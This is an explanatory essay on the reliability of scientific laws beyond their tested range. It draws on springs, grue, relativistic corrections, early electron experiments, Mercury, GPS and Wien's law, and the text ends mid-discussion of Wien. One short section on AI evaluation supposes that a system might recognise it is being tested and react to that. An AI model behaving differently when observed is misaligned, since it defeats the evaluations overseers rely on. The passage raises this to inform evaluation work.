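# Reliability of laws outside the range in which they were tested

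## What does a test over a limited range establish?

A scientific law states how quantities depend on one another, including in cases nobody has observed. People test a law under some conditions, such as certain speeds, temperatures or loads, and then rely on it under others. This often works. The best-known exception is Newtonian mechanics, the account of motion and gravity that Isaac Newton published in 1687, which passed two centuries of tests but is wrong at speeds near that of light. Philosophers of science have long asked how far tests support relying on a law outside the conditions tested, and engineers face the same question routinely. It now arises for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because developers test an AI system on some tasks and people use it on others.

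Someone hangs loads of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 newtons on a spring (a newton is roughly the weight of a small apple) and uses a ruler to measure stretches of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 centimetres. The obvious law is x = F, where x is the stretch in centimetres and F is the load in newtons. This is an instance of Hooke's law, under which a spring's stretch is proportional to the load. The same person now wants to hang 50 newtons on the spring, and the law gives a stretch of 50 centimetres.

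The *tested range* here is 1 to 5 newtons. Using the law at 3.5 newtons, between tested points, is *interpolation*, and using it at 50 newtons is *extrapolation*. The *precision* of the test is the smallest error it could have shown. If the ruler reads to half a millimetre, the tests show that x = F holds to within 0.05 centimetres at those five loads. The *domain of validity* is the set of conditions under which the law holds to a stated precision, whether or not anyone has tested them all. For this spring it might run up to 12 newtons, where the metal starts to deform permanently. That limit depends on the spring, not on which loads were tested, and the tester can't work it out from the five measurements.

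The range over which a law is valid depends on the precision required. In *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*, the American physicist Richard Feynman restates the old law that an object's mass never changes, specifying both a range and a precision. In his version, the mass changes by no more than one part in a million at speeds under 100 miles per second. For a precision of one part in a billion, the speed limit would have to be lower.

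### Many laws fit the same tests

The five readings do not single out x = F. Consider the formula

x = F + c(F − 1)(F − 2)(F − 3)(F − 4)(F − 5),

where c is any fixed number. At each tested load one of the brackets is zero, so the extra term vanishes and the formula matches every reading, whatever the value of c. Let c be one ten-millionth. Between 1 and 5 newtons the two laws then never differ by more than four billionths of a metre, which no ruler would show. At 50 newtons they differ by about 23 centimetres, and the second law gives a stretch of 73 centimetres where the first gave 50. A different c would produce any other stretch at 50 newtons that anyone cared to name.

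Interpolation is logically no safer than extrapolation. With c equal to 1, the second formula still fits all five readings but gives a stretch of 1.1 centimetres at 2.5 newtons. People would find this harder to believe than a surprise at 50 newtons, perhaps because such a curve has to leave the straight line and return to it between each pair of neighbouring tested loads, whereas past 5 newtons a rival formula only has to move away from the line.

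The Cambridge astronomer Harold Jeffreys (1948), in *Theory of Probability*, made the same point about a falling body. The usual formula for its distance below a fixed level at time t is s = a + ut + ½gt², where a is the distance at the start, u the speed at the start and g the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose an observer has measured the fall at several instants and the formula has fitted each time. Infinitely many other formulas fit at those instants but differ elsewhere. One more observation would rule out infinitely many of these but leave infinitely many others, which give different predictions for the observation after that.

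Real data make the problem worse, because measurements never fit the simple formula exactly. A longer polynomial can pass through every measurement, yet physicists keep the simple formula. Jeffreys argued that people choose the simplest law because they think it is the most likely to predict correctly. Some of his contemporaries held that the choice was only a matter of convenience, but he thought that nobody behaves as if it were. A town, for example, does not pay for a new tramway merely because the laws of electromagnetic induction are convenient. Jeffreys agreed that deductive logic gives no reason to expect the simplest law to predict best, and concluded that reasoning includes more than deductive logic.

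In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that using the past success of laws to justify relying on them in future is circular. The bread he ate before nourished him, and he expects the same of the next loaf that looks like it. He cannot establish this by strict demonstration, as in geometry, because the opposite involves no contradiction. He can easily conceive, for example, of something that falls from the clouds, looks like snow and tastes of salt. He cannot establish it from experience either, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle and surveys the attempts to do without it or to prove it. Some attempts settle for less than Hume asked and try to show only that the next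 loaf will probably nourish. Hume himself never suggested that people should stop learning from experience, a practice he attributed to custom. His problem is more general than the one about the curves. It applies to hanging 3 newtons on the spring for a second time as much as to hanging 50 for the first, so it does not help anyone tell a safe extrapolation from a reckless one.

The twentieth-century American philosopher Nelson Goodman found a difficulty that remains even if observed cases do support general laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* presents it through a gemologist who has found every emerald so far to be green. Goodman defined a new word, "grue", that applies to green things examined before a certain future time t and to blue things not examined before t. (No emerald has to change colour to be grue.) Every emerald the gemologist has examined is therefore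 grue as well as green. These observations fit "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green", but the first implies that the next emerald examined after t will be blue, and the second that it will be green. So observed cases cannot support every generalisation that fits them, and someone has to say which ones they do support. Banning words whose definitions mention a time does not solve the problem, because a language could start from "grue" and its mirror image "bleen", and in that language the definition of "green" would mention the time. Goodman's own answer was that people rightly prefer "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that they have used it in so many earlier predictions.

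The spring has its own version of grue, a law in which the stretch in centimetres equals the load in newtons up to 5 newtons and stays at 5 centimetres for every greater load. Many spring balances have a stop that limits their travel, and one with its stop at 5 centimetres would obey this law. It would therefore be unwise to dismiss a rival law merely because it looks contrived, as this one does by changing exactly where the tests end.

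### A range has more dimensions than its testers know

The range described so far covers only load, from 1 to 5 newtons. But the tester also used only one spring, at room temperature, and left each weight in place for about a minute. A 3-newton load that hangs for ten years, or in a furnace, is well within the tested range of loads but far outside the tested range of durations or temperatures. A full description of the tested range would have to list every condition that could affect the result and the values tested for each.

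Nobody can list every condition that might affect whether a law holds. *The Character of Physical Law* (Feynman, 1965) illustrates this with spinning tops. Newton believed that motion leaves mass unchanged, and a spinning top does weigh the same as a still one to within a very small fraction. Because speed turned out to matter, it may seem in hindsight that physicists should have claimed only that the mass stays the same when a top moves "not any faster than so-and-so". But if the experimenters had used tops of wood, copper and steel, caution would have required them to name those materials too, since they had not tried a radioactive top. In Feynman's words, "we do not know all the conditions that we need for an experiment". He took this as a reason for proposing laws beyond the observed range. It is also a problem for anyone who prefers to stay within that range, because a cautious version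 of the law is limited only by the conditions someone thought to list, and speed was chosen here because we now know it matters.

Some conditions escape notice because every test shares them. Feynman observes that a pendulum moved 20,000 miles away would not work properly, since it depends on the attraction of the earth. An experimenter who had only swung pendulums in one town might not think to list the earth as a condition. The date is another such condition. Physicists assume that a planet starting on its path a billion years from now would move as it would today, which holds only if gravity does not weaken in the meantime. Feynman admits that on this point "we are not really sure", and human observations of the planets cover only a tiny part of that time.

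Hume noticed the same problem in passing. People learn from experience about the objects they have examined, and they apply what they learn to others which "may be only in appearance similar". For example, two springs from different factories can look identical but stretch differently under the same load.

### Three ways for a law to fail

A law can fail outside its tested range. A spring law tested up to 5 newtons fails if the spring deforms at 12 newtons, and the constancy of mass failed at very high speed. Someone who applies the spring law at 50 newtons can at least see that the force is outside the tested range.

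A law can also fail inside the tested range when someone measures more finely. Suppose that the spring really follows x = F + 0.001F². At 5 newtons the extra term, called a *correction term*, is 0.025 centimetres, which is too small to see with the ruler. A microscope that reads to a thousandth of a centimetre would show it without any new loads. As Feynman tells the story, Johannes Kepler at one stage thought that the planets moved in circles with the sun a little off centre, but then found one of them, probably Mars, eight minutes of arc from its predicted position, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. He judged this too large an error for the observations he was using, which were Tycho Brahe's, so he gave up the circle and eventually arrived at the ellipse. The planet was in the same region as before, and the circle might well have passed if Tycho's instruments had been a few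 times coarser.

This kind of failure may matter a good deal to someone who extrapolates, even though the old law was good enough for everyone who used the coarser instrument. The spring's correction of 0.025 centimetres at 5 newtons grows to 2.5 centimetres at 50 newtons, even if the metal does not deform.

Finally, a law can fail along a dimension that nobody varied. Until 1956, according to the American Physical Society's short history *October 1956* (2022), physicists believed that all the known fundamental forces conserved parity. A process conserves parity if it goes exactly the same way when described in mirror-reversed coordinates, as the American standards institute NIST explains. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang went through the existing experiments and found good evidence for parity conservation in electromagnetism and in the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. They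 found none for the weak force, which is responsible for some kinds of radioactive decay. People had simply assumed that the law applied there too. Wolfgang Pauli wrote that he did not believe the Lord to be "a weak left-hander". Two days later, the APS history relates, the first data from an experiment by Chien-Shiung Wu suggested that Lee and Yang were right. The tests they had proposed took less than a year and confirmed their conjecture that the weak force does not conserve parity (Bietenholz 2024).

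Strictly speaking, the weak force also lay outside the tested range, but unlike with the overloaded spring, hardly anyone knew it. Physicists had confirmed parity conservation many times and could reasonably think of a weak decay as one more instance of the same law. Someone in that position extrapolates while believing that they are interpolating. More tests of the usual sort, however precise, would not have helped, because they would all have tested the other forces.

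### The same question for AI systems

An AI *evaluation* tests what an AI system can do (its capability) or how it tends to behave (its safety). Developers usually run evaluations before they release a system. *Deployment* is the use of the system on real tasks, by its developer or by others. No evaluation can include every case that arises in deployment. Suppose a system refuses 98 of 100 dangerous requests, each a single question in English. The score measures its behavior on those 100 requests. Using it to predict how the system will respond to next year's users requires extrapolating to other languages, longer conversations, and conditions that the evaluators did not think of.

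Each of these failures has a counterpart in AI evaluation. A system that handles one-hour tasks may fail at week-long ones. An error that occurs once in ten thousand requests has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of a hundred, so a larger sample of the same kind of request could overturn a clean result. Evaluators may also hold something constant without noticing. For instance, every case they try may be recognisable as a test, and an AI system, unlike a spring, might react to that. A test score also lacks a formula like Hooke's law, which predicts a definite extension at 50 newtons that a single measurement can refute. It is often unclear what a score of 98 out of 100 predicts for a case unlike the hundred tested.

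## Where does Newtonian mechanics fail, and by how much?

Physicists can calculate the correction term for Newtonian mechanics at any speed by comparing its predictions with those of special relativity, which Albert Einstein published in 1905. Special relativity is the *successor theory* to Newton's, meaning a later theory that reproduces the older one's predictions in part of its range and replaces them elsewhere.

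In Newtonian mechanics a body of mass m and speed v has momentum mv, which measures how hard it is to stop or deflect, and kinetic energy ½mv², the energy it has because it is moving. Janssen and Mecklenburg (2004), in *Electromagnetic Models of the Electron*, set these beside the relativistic formulas:

momentum = γmv

total energy = γmc²

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, and the factor γ (gamma) is

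γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

A body at rest has γ = 1, and so a total energy of mc². When it moves, its kinetic energy is the energy above that amount, (γ − 1)mc². As v approaches c, γ grows without limit, so no finite amount of energy can bring a body with mass up to the speed of light.

Physicists have often described the factor γ as an increase in mass, as Feynman did when he restated Newton's law. Rivadulla (2004), in *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*, argues that this is a mistake. He holds that a body's mass is the same whether or not it moves, and that only its momentum and energy depart from Newton's formulas. Einstein also advised against describing mass as increasing with speed, in a letter of 1948. Both descriptions give the same predictions, but readers of the early experiments will find the results reported as changes in the electron's mass.

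### The size of the error

For momentum, the relativistic value is simply γ times the Newtonian one. The comparison for kinetic energy takes a few more steps. Write x for v²/c², so that γ is (1 − x) to the power −½. The binomial series for this, which works whenever x is less than 1, is

γ = 1 + (1/2)x + (3/8)x² + (5/16)x³ + …

Subtracting 1 and multiplying by mc² gives the kinetic energy:

(γ − 1)mc² = mc² [(1/2)x + (3/8)x² + (5/16)x³ + …]

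Now take (1/2)x outside the bracket. Since mc² times (1/2)x is just ½mv², the result is

(γ − 1)mc² = ½mv² [1 + (3/4)(v/c)² + (5/8)(v/c)⁴ + …]

The part in front of the bracket is Newton's kinetic energy, and the bracket is the number by which one has to multiply it.

| Moving body | Speed | Relativistic momentum ÷ Newtonian | Relativistic kinetic energy ÷ Newtonian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 30 m/s | 1 + 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 + 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
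| Airliner | 250 m/s | 1 + 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 + 5.2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Earth in its orbit | 30 km/s | 1 + 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 + 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Particle | 0.1c | 1.005 | 1.008 |
| Particle | 0.5c | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| Particle | 0.9c | 2.29 | 3.20 |
| Particle | 0.99c | 7.09 | 12.4 |

At low speeds only the first correction matters, and it grows with the square of the speed. The Earth moves a thousand times as fast as the car, so its error is a million times as large. Near the speed of light the later corrections add up to more than the first. At 0.99c the first correction alone would give a ratio of 1.74, but the full ratio is 12.4. Even a physicist who had measured the first correction at low speed could not have used it to calculate the error near c.

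The table also shows why nobody noticed these errors. A car of 1,500 kilograms at 30 metres per second has a kinetic energy of 675,000 joules, to which relativity adds about five billionths of a joule. No test on a machine, a pendulum or a cannonball could have detected so small a difference. Astronomers worked far more precisely. By the end of the nineteenth century, Newtonian theory predicted the positions of planets to within roughly 2 or 3 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), according to the philosopher of science George Smith in *Closing the Loop*. That is about two parts in a million of a full circle, while the correction to the Earth's kinetic energy is 7.5 parts in a billion. A single comparison of a planet's predicted and observed positions could not have revealed an error of that size, although errors that build up over many orbits could become large enough to detect.

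### Fast electrons

Electrons were the first bodies that anyone could test at speeds where the error is large. The electrons in cathode rays, the beams inside a vacuum tube, moved at about a fifth to a third of the speed of light, where γ is only 1.02 to 1.06. Radium emits much faster electrons, then called Becquerel rays and now beta rays. Kaufmann (1901), in *The magnetic and electrical deflectability of the Bequerel rays*, used them to measure how an electron's charge-to-mass ratio depends on its speed.

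In Göttingen, Walter Kaufmann put a grain of radium bromide about a millimetre long at the bottom of a small brass box and pumped out the air. A narrow beam of electrons passed through a hole to a photographic plate. An electric field pushed the electrons in one direction, and a magnetic field pushed them at right angles to it. The magnetic deflection depends on an electron's momentum, and the electric deflection on its momentum multiplied by its speed, so measuring both gives the speed and the charge-to-mass ratio separately. The radium emitted electrons at many speeds, so they traced a curve on the plate, with the fastest ones nearest to the undeflected spot. After 48 hours Kaufmann reversed the electric field and exposed the same plate for another 48, which gave a second curve that mirrored the first. The electric deflection, half the distance between the curves, was between 0.6 and 2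 millimetres.

If mass were constant, as in Newtonian mechanics, Kaufmann should have measured the same charge-to-mass ratio for electrons at every speed. He found 1.31 × 10⁷ (in the units then in use) at 0.787c and 0.77 × 10⁷ at 0.907c. He thought his absolute values were accurate to about 5%, so the 41% fall was far too large to be a measurement error. Physicists assumed that the electron's charge was the same at all speeds (Potters, 2019, *Heuristics versus Norms*), so they attributed the change to its mass.

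Kaufmann attributed the increase in the electron's apparent mass to its electromagnetic field, not to a failure of Newtonian mechanics. A moving charge carries this field with it, which makes the charge harder to accelerate, as if it had extra mass. He divided the electron's mass into a constant "real" part and an "apparent" part that grew with speed, and fitted a formula on that basis. The formula matched four of his five points to within 3.5%. The fifth, at 0.945c, was the furthest outside the old range of speeds. He left it out of the fit because its deflection was too small to measure well, and the formula was off by about 17% there.

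Other physicists soon proposed different formulas for the apparent mass, depending on what they thought an electron was. The German theorist Max Abraham treated it as a rigid charged sphere. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz thought it flattened in the direction of motion, which led him to the same mass formula that Einstein later derived without assuming anything about the electron's shape. According to Potters, Abraham also pointed out that Kaufmann had used a formula for the wrong direction of acceleration. Kaufmann reanalysed his data, repeated the experiment with better equipment, and announced that the results confirmed Abraham's theory. But in 1904 Lorentz showed that his own formula fitted the results equally well, according to *Hazy spots on photographic plates*, a history of these experiments.

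Kaufmann published a third set of measurements in 1906 to settle the matter, and claimed that they refuted both Lorentz and Einstein. This was the first experimental test of relativity. Max Planck reworked the data and thought they were not decisive. In his 1907 review of relativity, in the Einstein Papers, Einstein accepted that the deviations were systematic and well beyond Kaufmann's stated errors. He wrote that only more varied observations could decide whether the experiment had an unknown source of error or relativity was wrong. As the editors of the Einstein Papers explain, he still thought the rival theories were unlikely to be right, because broader theories did not support their assumptions about the electron.

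Alfred Bucherer, a physicist in Bonn, instead set the electric and magnetic forces against each other so that, in any given direction, they cancelled only for electrons of one speed. Those electrons got through, and the magnetic field alone then bent their path on the way to the plate. For each speed, he used the competing formulas to calculate the charge-to-mass ratio of an electron at rest. The correct formula should give the same ratio at every speed. In September 1908 Bucherer sent Einstein the figures in the last two columns below. Dividing his relativistic figures by γ gives the Newtonian column, in which mass does not depend on speed.

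| Speed | Newtonian | Older electromagnetic theory | Relativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.318c | 1.61 | 1.676 | 1.695 |
| 0.379c | 1.58 | 1.678 | 1.706 |
| 0.429c | 1.54 | 1.670 | 1.706 |
| 0.516c | 1.46 | 1.648 | 1.704 |
| 0.688c | 1.24 | 1.578 | 1.705 |

The Newtonian figures fall by 23% and those from the older electromagnetic theory by about 6%, while the relativistic ones stay within 1% of each other. Bucherer attributed their slightly low first value to a 62-hour exposure during which he had trouble regulating the current. He had proposed a rival model of the electron, and he told Einstein in another letter that the result surprised him because he had still trusted Kaufmann's measurements when he began. Wishful thinking is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a fault in the apparatus is still possible.

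Bucherer's critics suspected such a fault. Replying to one of them, he defended his comparison of the formulas but acknowledged that stray fields around his charged plates affected the absolute values. Some doubted the whole method. In 1908 the American chemist Gilbert Lewis found it "almost incredible" that anyone could measure the tiny displacement of a hazy spot as precisely as Kaufmann claimed. Thirty years later C. T. Zahn and A. H. Spees still argued that a fairly sharp line on a plate did not prove that the experiment had worked properly. According to the editors of the Einstein Papers, almost a decade passed after Einstein's review before physicists had generally accepted data, which supported relativity.

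The argument lasted so long because the proposed replacements were close together. At half the speed of light, Abraham's formula gives 1.12 times the Newtonian momentum, and the relativistic formula gives 1.15 times. An experiment accurate to 5% can't distinguish them. With the same accuracy at 0.9c, an experiment can exclude Newton's formula, which is too low by more than half if relativity is right. Kaufmann's first plates were good enough to show that Newton's formula was wrong at high speed, but not to establish what should replace it.

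### Timing electrons of known energy

Bertozzi (1962), in *The Ultimate Speed*, tested the relation between kinetic energy and speed more directly. William Bertozzi made this educational film of his experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and published the results as a paper in 1964. He accelerated electrons to energies between 0.5 and 15 MeV and timed them over 8.4 metres. (One MeV is the energy that an electron gains from a million volts.)

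Newton's formula gives a 0.5 MeV electron a speed of 1.4c and a 15 MeV electron a speed of 7.7c, while the relativistic formula gives 0.86c and 0.9995c. Light travels the 8.4 metres used in Bertozzi's experiment in 28 billionths of a second, so the 15 MeV electrons should have taken less than 4 billionths on Newton's theory and just over 28 on Einstein's. Bertozzi found that the electrons' speed levelled off at the speed of light, in agreement with relativity. His measurements had errors of around 10%, which is too large to choose between Abraham's theory and Lorentz's, but made little difference here because the Newtonian and relativistic predictions at 15 MeV differed by a factor of more than seven.

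Bertozzi checked whether the electrons had received the energy that the voltage implied, because an electric field might push less effectively on something already moving fast. In two of the trials, he measured the heat that the electrons produced when they hit their target, and it agreed with the voltage, according to Genesee Community College's *The Ultimate Speed*, a laboratory sheet based on the film. The electrons had received the extra energy, but it had barely increased their speed.

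### Mercury's orbit

Mercury travels at about 47 kilometres per second, which is ordinary for a planet, and astronomers had long checked its position against Newtonian predictions. The point of its elliptical orbit nearest the sun, called the perihelion, moves slowly around the sun. According to Newtonian mechanics, the pull of the other planets should shift the perihelion by about 530 arcseconds a century, but astronomers observed a shift about 43 arcseconds larger.

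Mercury orbits the sun about 415 times a century, so the unexplained shift in its orbit is only a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit. Astronomers could predict planets' positions only to within 2 or 3 arcseconds, so they could not have detected the shift from a single orbit. But the shifts all go in the same direction, and over enough orbits they add up to an amount visible through a telescope. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported the discrepancy in 1859, before anyone had measured a fast electron, and astronomers at first looked for an unseen planet that might be causing it.

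Newtonian mechanics failed for Mercury's orbit within the tested range of speeds, in a way that more precise measurement can reveal. Here, a long run of observations made up for the lack of a better instrument because the error accumulated with each orbit. Not every small error does. If the correction had pushed Mercury forward on one half of its orbit and back by the same amount on the other, the discrepancy would have been no larger after a hundred years than after one.

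Special relativity does not explain the 43 arcseconds. If one keeps Newton's law of gravity and replaces only his momentum with γmv, the perihelion advances by about 7 arcseconds a century. The rest required a new theory of gravity, general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 and which treats gravity as a curvature of space and time. It adds to each orbit an advance, in radians, of

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)],

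where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the sun, a half the length of the ellipse, and e a measure of how far the ellipse departs from a circle. For Mercury this comes to 0.104 arcseconds an orbit, or 43 a century.

Newtonian gravity is a good approximation to general relativity when speeds are low and gravity is weak, as Rivadulla notes, though philosophers dispute whether this makes it a special case. Its domain of validity is therefore limited by the strength of gravity as well as by speed. Among the planets, Mercury is closest to the sun, so the sun's gravity is strongest there. Anyone who described the tested range by speed alone would have missed the limit set by the strength of gravity.

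### Satellite clocks

The corrections now matter in ordinary technology too. A receiver for the Global Positioning System (GPS) finds its distance from a satellite by timing a radio signal, which travels at the speed of light. Newtonian mechanics assumes that time passes at the same rate for everyone, but in relativity a moving clock runs slow by the factor γ. GPS satellites move at about 3.9 kilometres per second, so their clocks lose about 7 microseconds a day, calculated from the first correction term in the series for γ, ½(v/c)². Gravity is also weaker at their height of some 20,000 kilometres, and according to general relativity this makes the clocks gain about 45 microseconds a day, so overall they run fast by about 38 microseconds a day.

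Relativity makes the satellite clocks gain 38 microseconds a day. Light travels more than 11 kilometres in that time, so ignoring relativity would put the measured distance to each satellite out by that much after one day. The resulting error in position would be smaller, because a receiver also solves for the error in its own clock, and this absorbs any drift that all the satellites share. Engineers remove most of the drift before launch by setting the satellite clocks to run slow, at 10.22999999543 megahertz instead of 10.23. The satellites move much more slowly than the Earth does in its orbit, and the correction for their speed is less than one part in ten billion, which matters only because atomic clocks are precise enough to show it.

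## How much do tests inside the range say about what lies outside it?

Tests of Newtonian mechanics at planetary speeds can limit its error at higher speeds, but how tightly depends on how we assume that error grows with speed.

Suppose a physicist tests Newton's formula for kinetic energy on a body moving at 30 kilometres per second, about the speed of the Earth in its orbit, and finds no deviation as large as one part in a million. If any deviation grows as the square of the speed, it could be at most 1% at 3,000 kilometres per second, and at most 100% at 30,000 kilometres per second, a tenth of the speed of light. If it grows as the fourth power, the upper limit reaches 100% at only about 950 kilometres per second.

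In general, if a test at speed v₀ finds no deviation larger than ε, and deviations grow as the nth power of speed, then the deviation at speed v is at most

ε(v/v₀)ⁿ.

The table gives this limit for three values of n.

| Speed | Deviation grows as speed | As speed squared | As the fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 km/s | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 3,000 km/s | 0.01% | 1% | over 100% |
| 30,000 km/s | 0.1% | 100% | over 100% |

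The physicist could improve the test by measuring more precisely or at a higher speed. Raising the test speed helps more when the deviation grows faster with speed. Measuring a hundred times more precisely raises the speed at which the limit reaches 100% tenfold if n is 2, but only about threefold if n is 4. Testing at ten times the speed with the old precision makes every limit 100 times tighter if n is 2 and 10,000 times tighter if n is 4.

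The physicist can't work out n from the results, because a test that finds no deviation gives no curve to fit. There is a reason to expect n to be 2. A body's energy should not depend on whether it moves left or right, so if the deviation varies smoothly with speed, its series contains only even powers, and at low speeds the squared term is normally the largest. Relativity fits this pattern. Its correction at a tenth of the speed of light is only 0.8%, so the limit of 100% would have been correct but very loose. But the argument doesn't guarantee that there is a squared term, and it applies only at low speeds.

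If a law starts to deviate only at a threshold, tests below the threshold don't limit the error above it. The spring from the first section deforms at 12 newtons, so even a very precise measurement of its stretch at 5 newtons doesn't limit the error at 13. Water gets steadily thicker as it cools towards 0°C, and someone who had only measured how it flows would not guess that it was about to freeze.

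### Laws that make the same predictions

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives a more general form of the same point. For two competing laws it reads

odds after the tests = odds before the tests × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio of two laws is the probability of the test results if the first law is true, divided by their probability if the second is true. When both laws make the same predictions throughout the tested range, this ratio is 1, so the tests don't change the odds between them. Those odds still depend only on the *priors*, the probabilities someone gave each law before the tests.

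Tests inside the range can raise the probability of a prediction outside it, but only up to a limit. Suppose that before hanging any weights, someone gives a 60% probability to the straight-line law x = F, 20% to a balance that follows the same line but has a stop at 5 centimetres, and 20% to a softer spring with x = 1.2F. Readings at 1 to 5 newtons eliminate the softer spring. The straight line rises to 75% and the balance with a stop to 25%, so a stretch of 50 centimetres at 50 newtons becomes more probable. More readings between 1 and 5 newtons, however many, would not change the 3 to 1 odds between the two remaining laws, because both predict the same stretches in that range.

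Repeated measurements can distinguish between laws that nearly agree within the tested range. The first section's spring with a small correction term, x = F + 0.001F², differs from the straight line by a quarter of a millimetre at 5 newtons. If each reading has an error of about half a millimetre, one set of five readings will typically shift the odds between these two laws by a factor of only 1.2. A hundred sets would shift them by a factor of several hundred million, provided that the errors are independent. They may not be, because a ruler with slightly wrong markings would give the same error every time, and repetition would not remove it.

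Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, argues that even a large amount of data does not overwhelm the choice of prior when the form of the law itself is uncertain, contrary to what Bayesians often say. His example is a sequence of ten yes-or-no results. A completely general model must assign a probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences, which takes 1,023 adjustable numbers, and there are only ten results to fix them. Every further result doubles the number of possible sequences. Statisticians usually cut the 1,023 numbers to one by assuming, rather than learning from the data, that each result is an independent draw with the same probability of a yes.

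### What simplicity can add

Part of the preference for simple laws that Jeffreys defended does not require a prior that favours them. A rival to the straight line x = F might be x = F + kF², with k equally likely, before the tests, to be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. Most of these values would bend the line visibly, since k = 0.1 adds 2.5 centimetres at 5 newtons. If the readings fall on the straight line to within the ruler's error, only values of k within about 0.003 of zero still fit well. The probability of the readings under the rival, averaged over all possible values of k, is then about a fiftieth of their probability under x = F. The readings therefore raise the odds of the simpler law against its rival by a factor of about 50, because the rival spread its probability over many outcomes that did not happen.

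This gain covers only departures that would have shown up between 1 and 5 newtons. The readings don't rule out k = 0.003, which adds 7.5 centimetres at 50 newtons. The gain also doesn't apply to laws that follow the straight line up to 6 or 12 newtons and then bend, because these laws give the readings the same probability as the straight line does.

Preferring the straight line to those laws requires giving it a higher prior, and someone who starts with odds of 9 to 1 in its favour will still have those odds after the tests. The most natural defence of such odds is a record of how often simple laws have held when people extended their range, but that is evidence about other laws, not about this spring. There is also the old problem that simplicity depends on the language in which a law is stated, as with "green" and "grue".

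Even setting these doubts aside, we can learn little from a law's simplicity about where it will stop working. The formula x = F is equally simple for a spring that deforms at 12 newtons and one that deforms at 1,200. A preference for simple laws may justify going somewhat beyond the tests, but it gives no more reason to trust the law at 6 newtons than at 600.

### The prediction interval for a fitted line

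Statisticians have a standard formula for how the uncertainty of a prediction grows with distance from the data. Someone fits a straight line to n readings, taken at values of x that average x̄. (Here x is the quantity that the tester varied, so for the spring it is the load.) The variance of a new reading at x₀, measured from the line's prediction, is

s²[1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx],

where s measures the scatter of the readings about the line, and Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the tested values from their average. The 1 in the bracket stands for the scatter of the new reading itself. The 1/n allows for error in the height of the line, and the last term for error in its slope, which does more damage the further out one goes.

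For tests at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 newtons, the average is 3 and Sxx is 10. The bracket is 1.2 at x₀ = 3 and 30.1 at x₀ = 20. The prediction interval's width is proportional to the square root of the bracket, so it is five times as wide at 20 newtons as at 3. If s is 0.05 centimetres, the 95% interval extends 0.17 centimetres either side of the prediction at 3 newtons, 0.87 centimetres at 20 newtons and 2.4 centimetres at 50 newtons.

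All these intervals assume that the line stays straight. At 20 newtons the spring has already deformed, and at 50 the rival formula from the first section gave a stretch 23 centimetres longer than the straight line did, a difference about ten times larger than the interval extends. More readings at the same loads narrow the interval but don't make the assumption any safer. With a hundred readings at each of the five loads, the interval at 20 newtons is only about 14% wider than the one at 3, even though nobody has hung more than 5 newtons on the spring.

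Draper distinguishes uncertainty about a model's parameters, such as the slope of a line, from uncertainty about its structure, such as whether the relation is a line at all. Statisticians routinely allow for the first but much less often for the second. He uses oil prices to show what can happen when structural uncertainty is neglected. In 1980 a working group at Stanford University ran ten leading economic models on twelve scenarios for supply, demand and growth. Its report concentrated on one reference scenario, for which the models gave an average 1986 price of about $39 a barrel and an implied 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. One of the other eleven scenarios somewhat resembled what happened, and when Draper combined all twelve, a price of $13 was unlikely but plausible.

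### Wien's radiation law

In physics, the error can also grow in a way that neither a power of speed nor a sharp threshold describes. A black body is an object that absorbs all the light that falls on it, and a small hole in the wall of a hot oven comes close to being one. In 1896 the German physicist Wilhelm Wien published a formula for the intensity E of the radiation that a black body gives off at wavelength λ and absolute temperature T:

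E = Aλ⁻⁵e^(−B/λT),

where A and B are constants. The formula that Max Planck put in its place in 1900 is

E = Aλ⁻⁵/(e^(B/λT) − 1).

Wien's formula divided by Planck's is 1 − e^(−B/λT), so Wien's result is too low by the fraction e^(−B/λT). The modern value of B is about 14,400 when λ is in micrometres and T is in kelvins. For a body at 1,600 kelvins, this gives the following shortfalls.

| Wavelength (micrometres) | Shortfall of Wien's formula |
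|---|---|
| 0.6 (orange light) | 0.00003% |
| 1.2 | 0.06% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 17.9 | 61% |
| 51.2 | 84% |

If a physicist with near-perfect instruments had detected the error at 0.6 micrometres and assumed that it grew as the square of the wavelength, they would have expected an error of about 0.2% at 51.2 micrometres.

The first sign of trouble with Wien's formula was that B did not stay constant. Rubens and Kurlbaum (1901) report in *On the Heat-Radiation of Long Wave-Length Emitted by Black Bodies* that Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim fitted the formula one wavelength at a time and needed a B of 13,900 at 1.2 micrometres and 16,400 at 5 micrometres. At 17.9 micrometres no single value fitted, and B had to increase from 17,200 to 27,600 as the temperature rose. Friedrich Paschen, meanwhile, kept finding exact agreement with Wien. The two groups' results agreed well at short wavelengths and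 low temperatures, where every formula then under discussion gives nearly the same intensities.

In 1898 Hermann Beckmann had measured at longer wavelengths, 24 and 32 micrometres, and needed a B of 26,000. His supervisor, Heinrich Rubens, tried to save the theory by attributing the discrepancy to measurement errors, according to the encyclopedia article *Rubens, Heinrich (Henri Leopold)*. Beckmann's readings did follow a Wien curve, but with the wrong constant. Rubens and Kurlbaum later explained that his temperatures, none above about 600°C, covered too small a range for the shape of the curve to show that Wien's law was failing.

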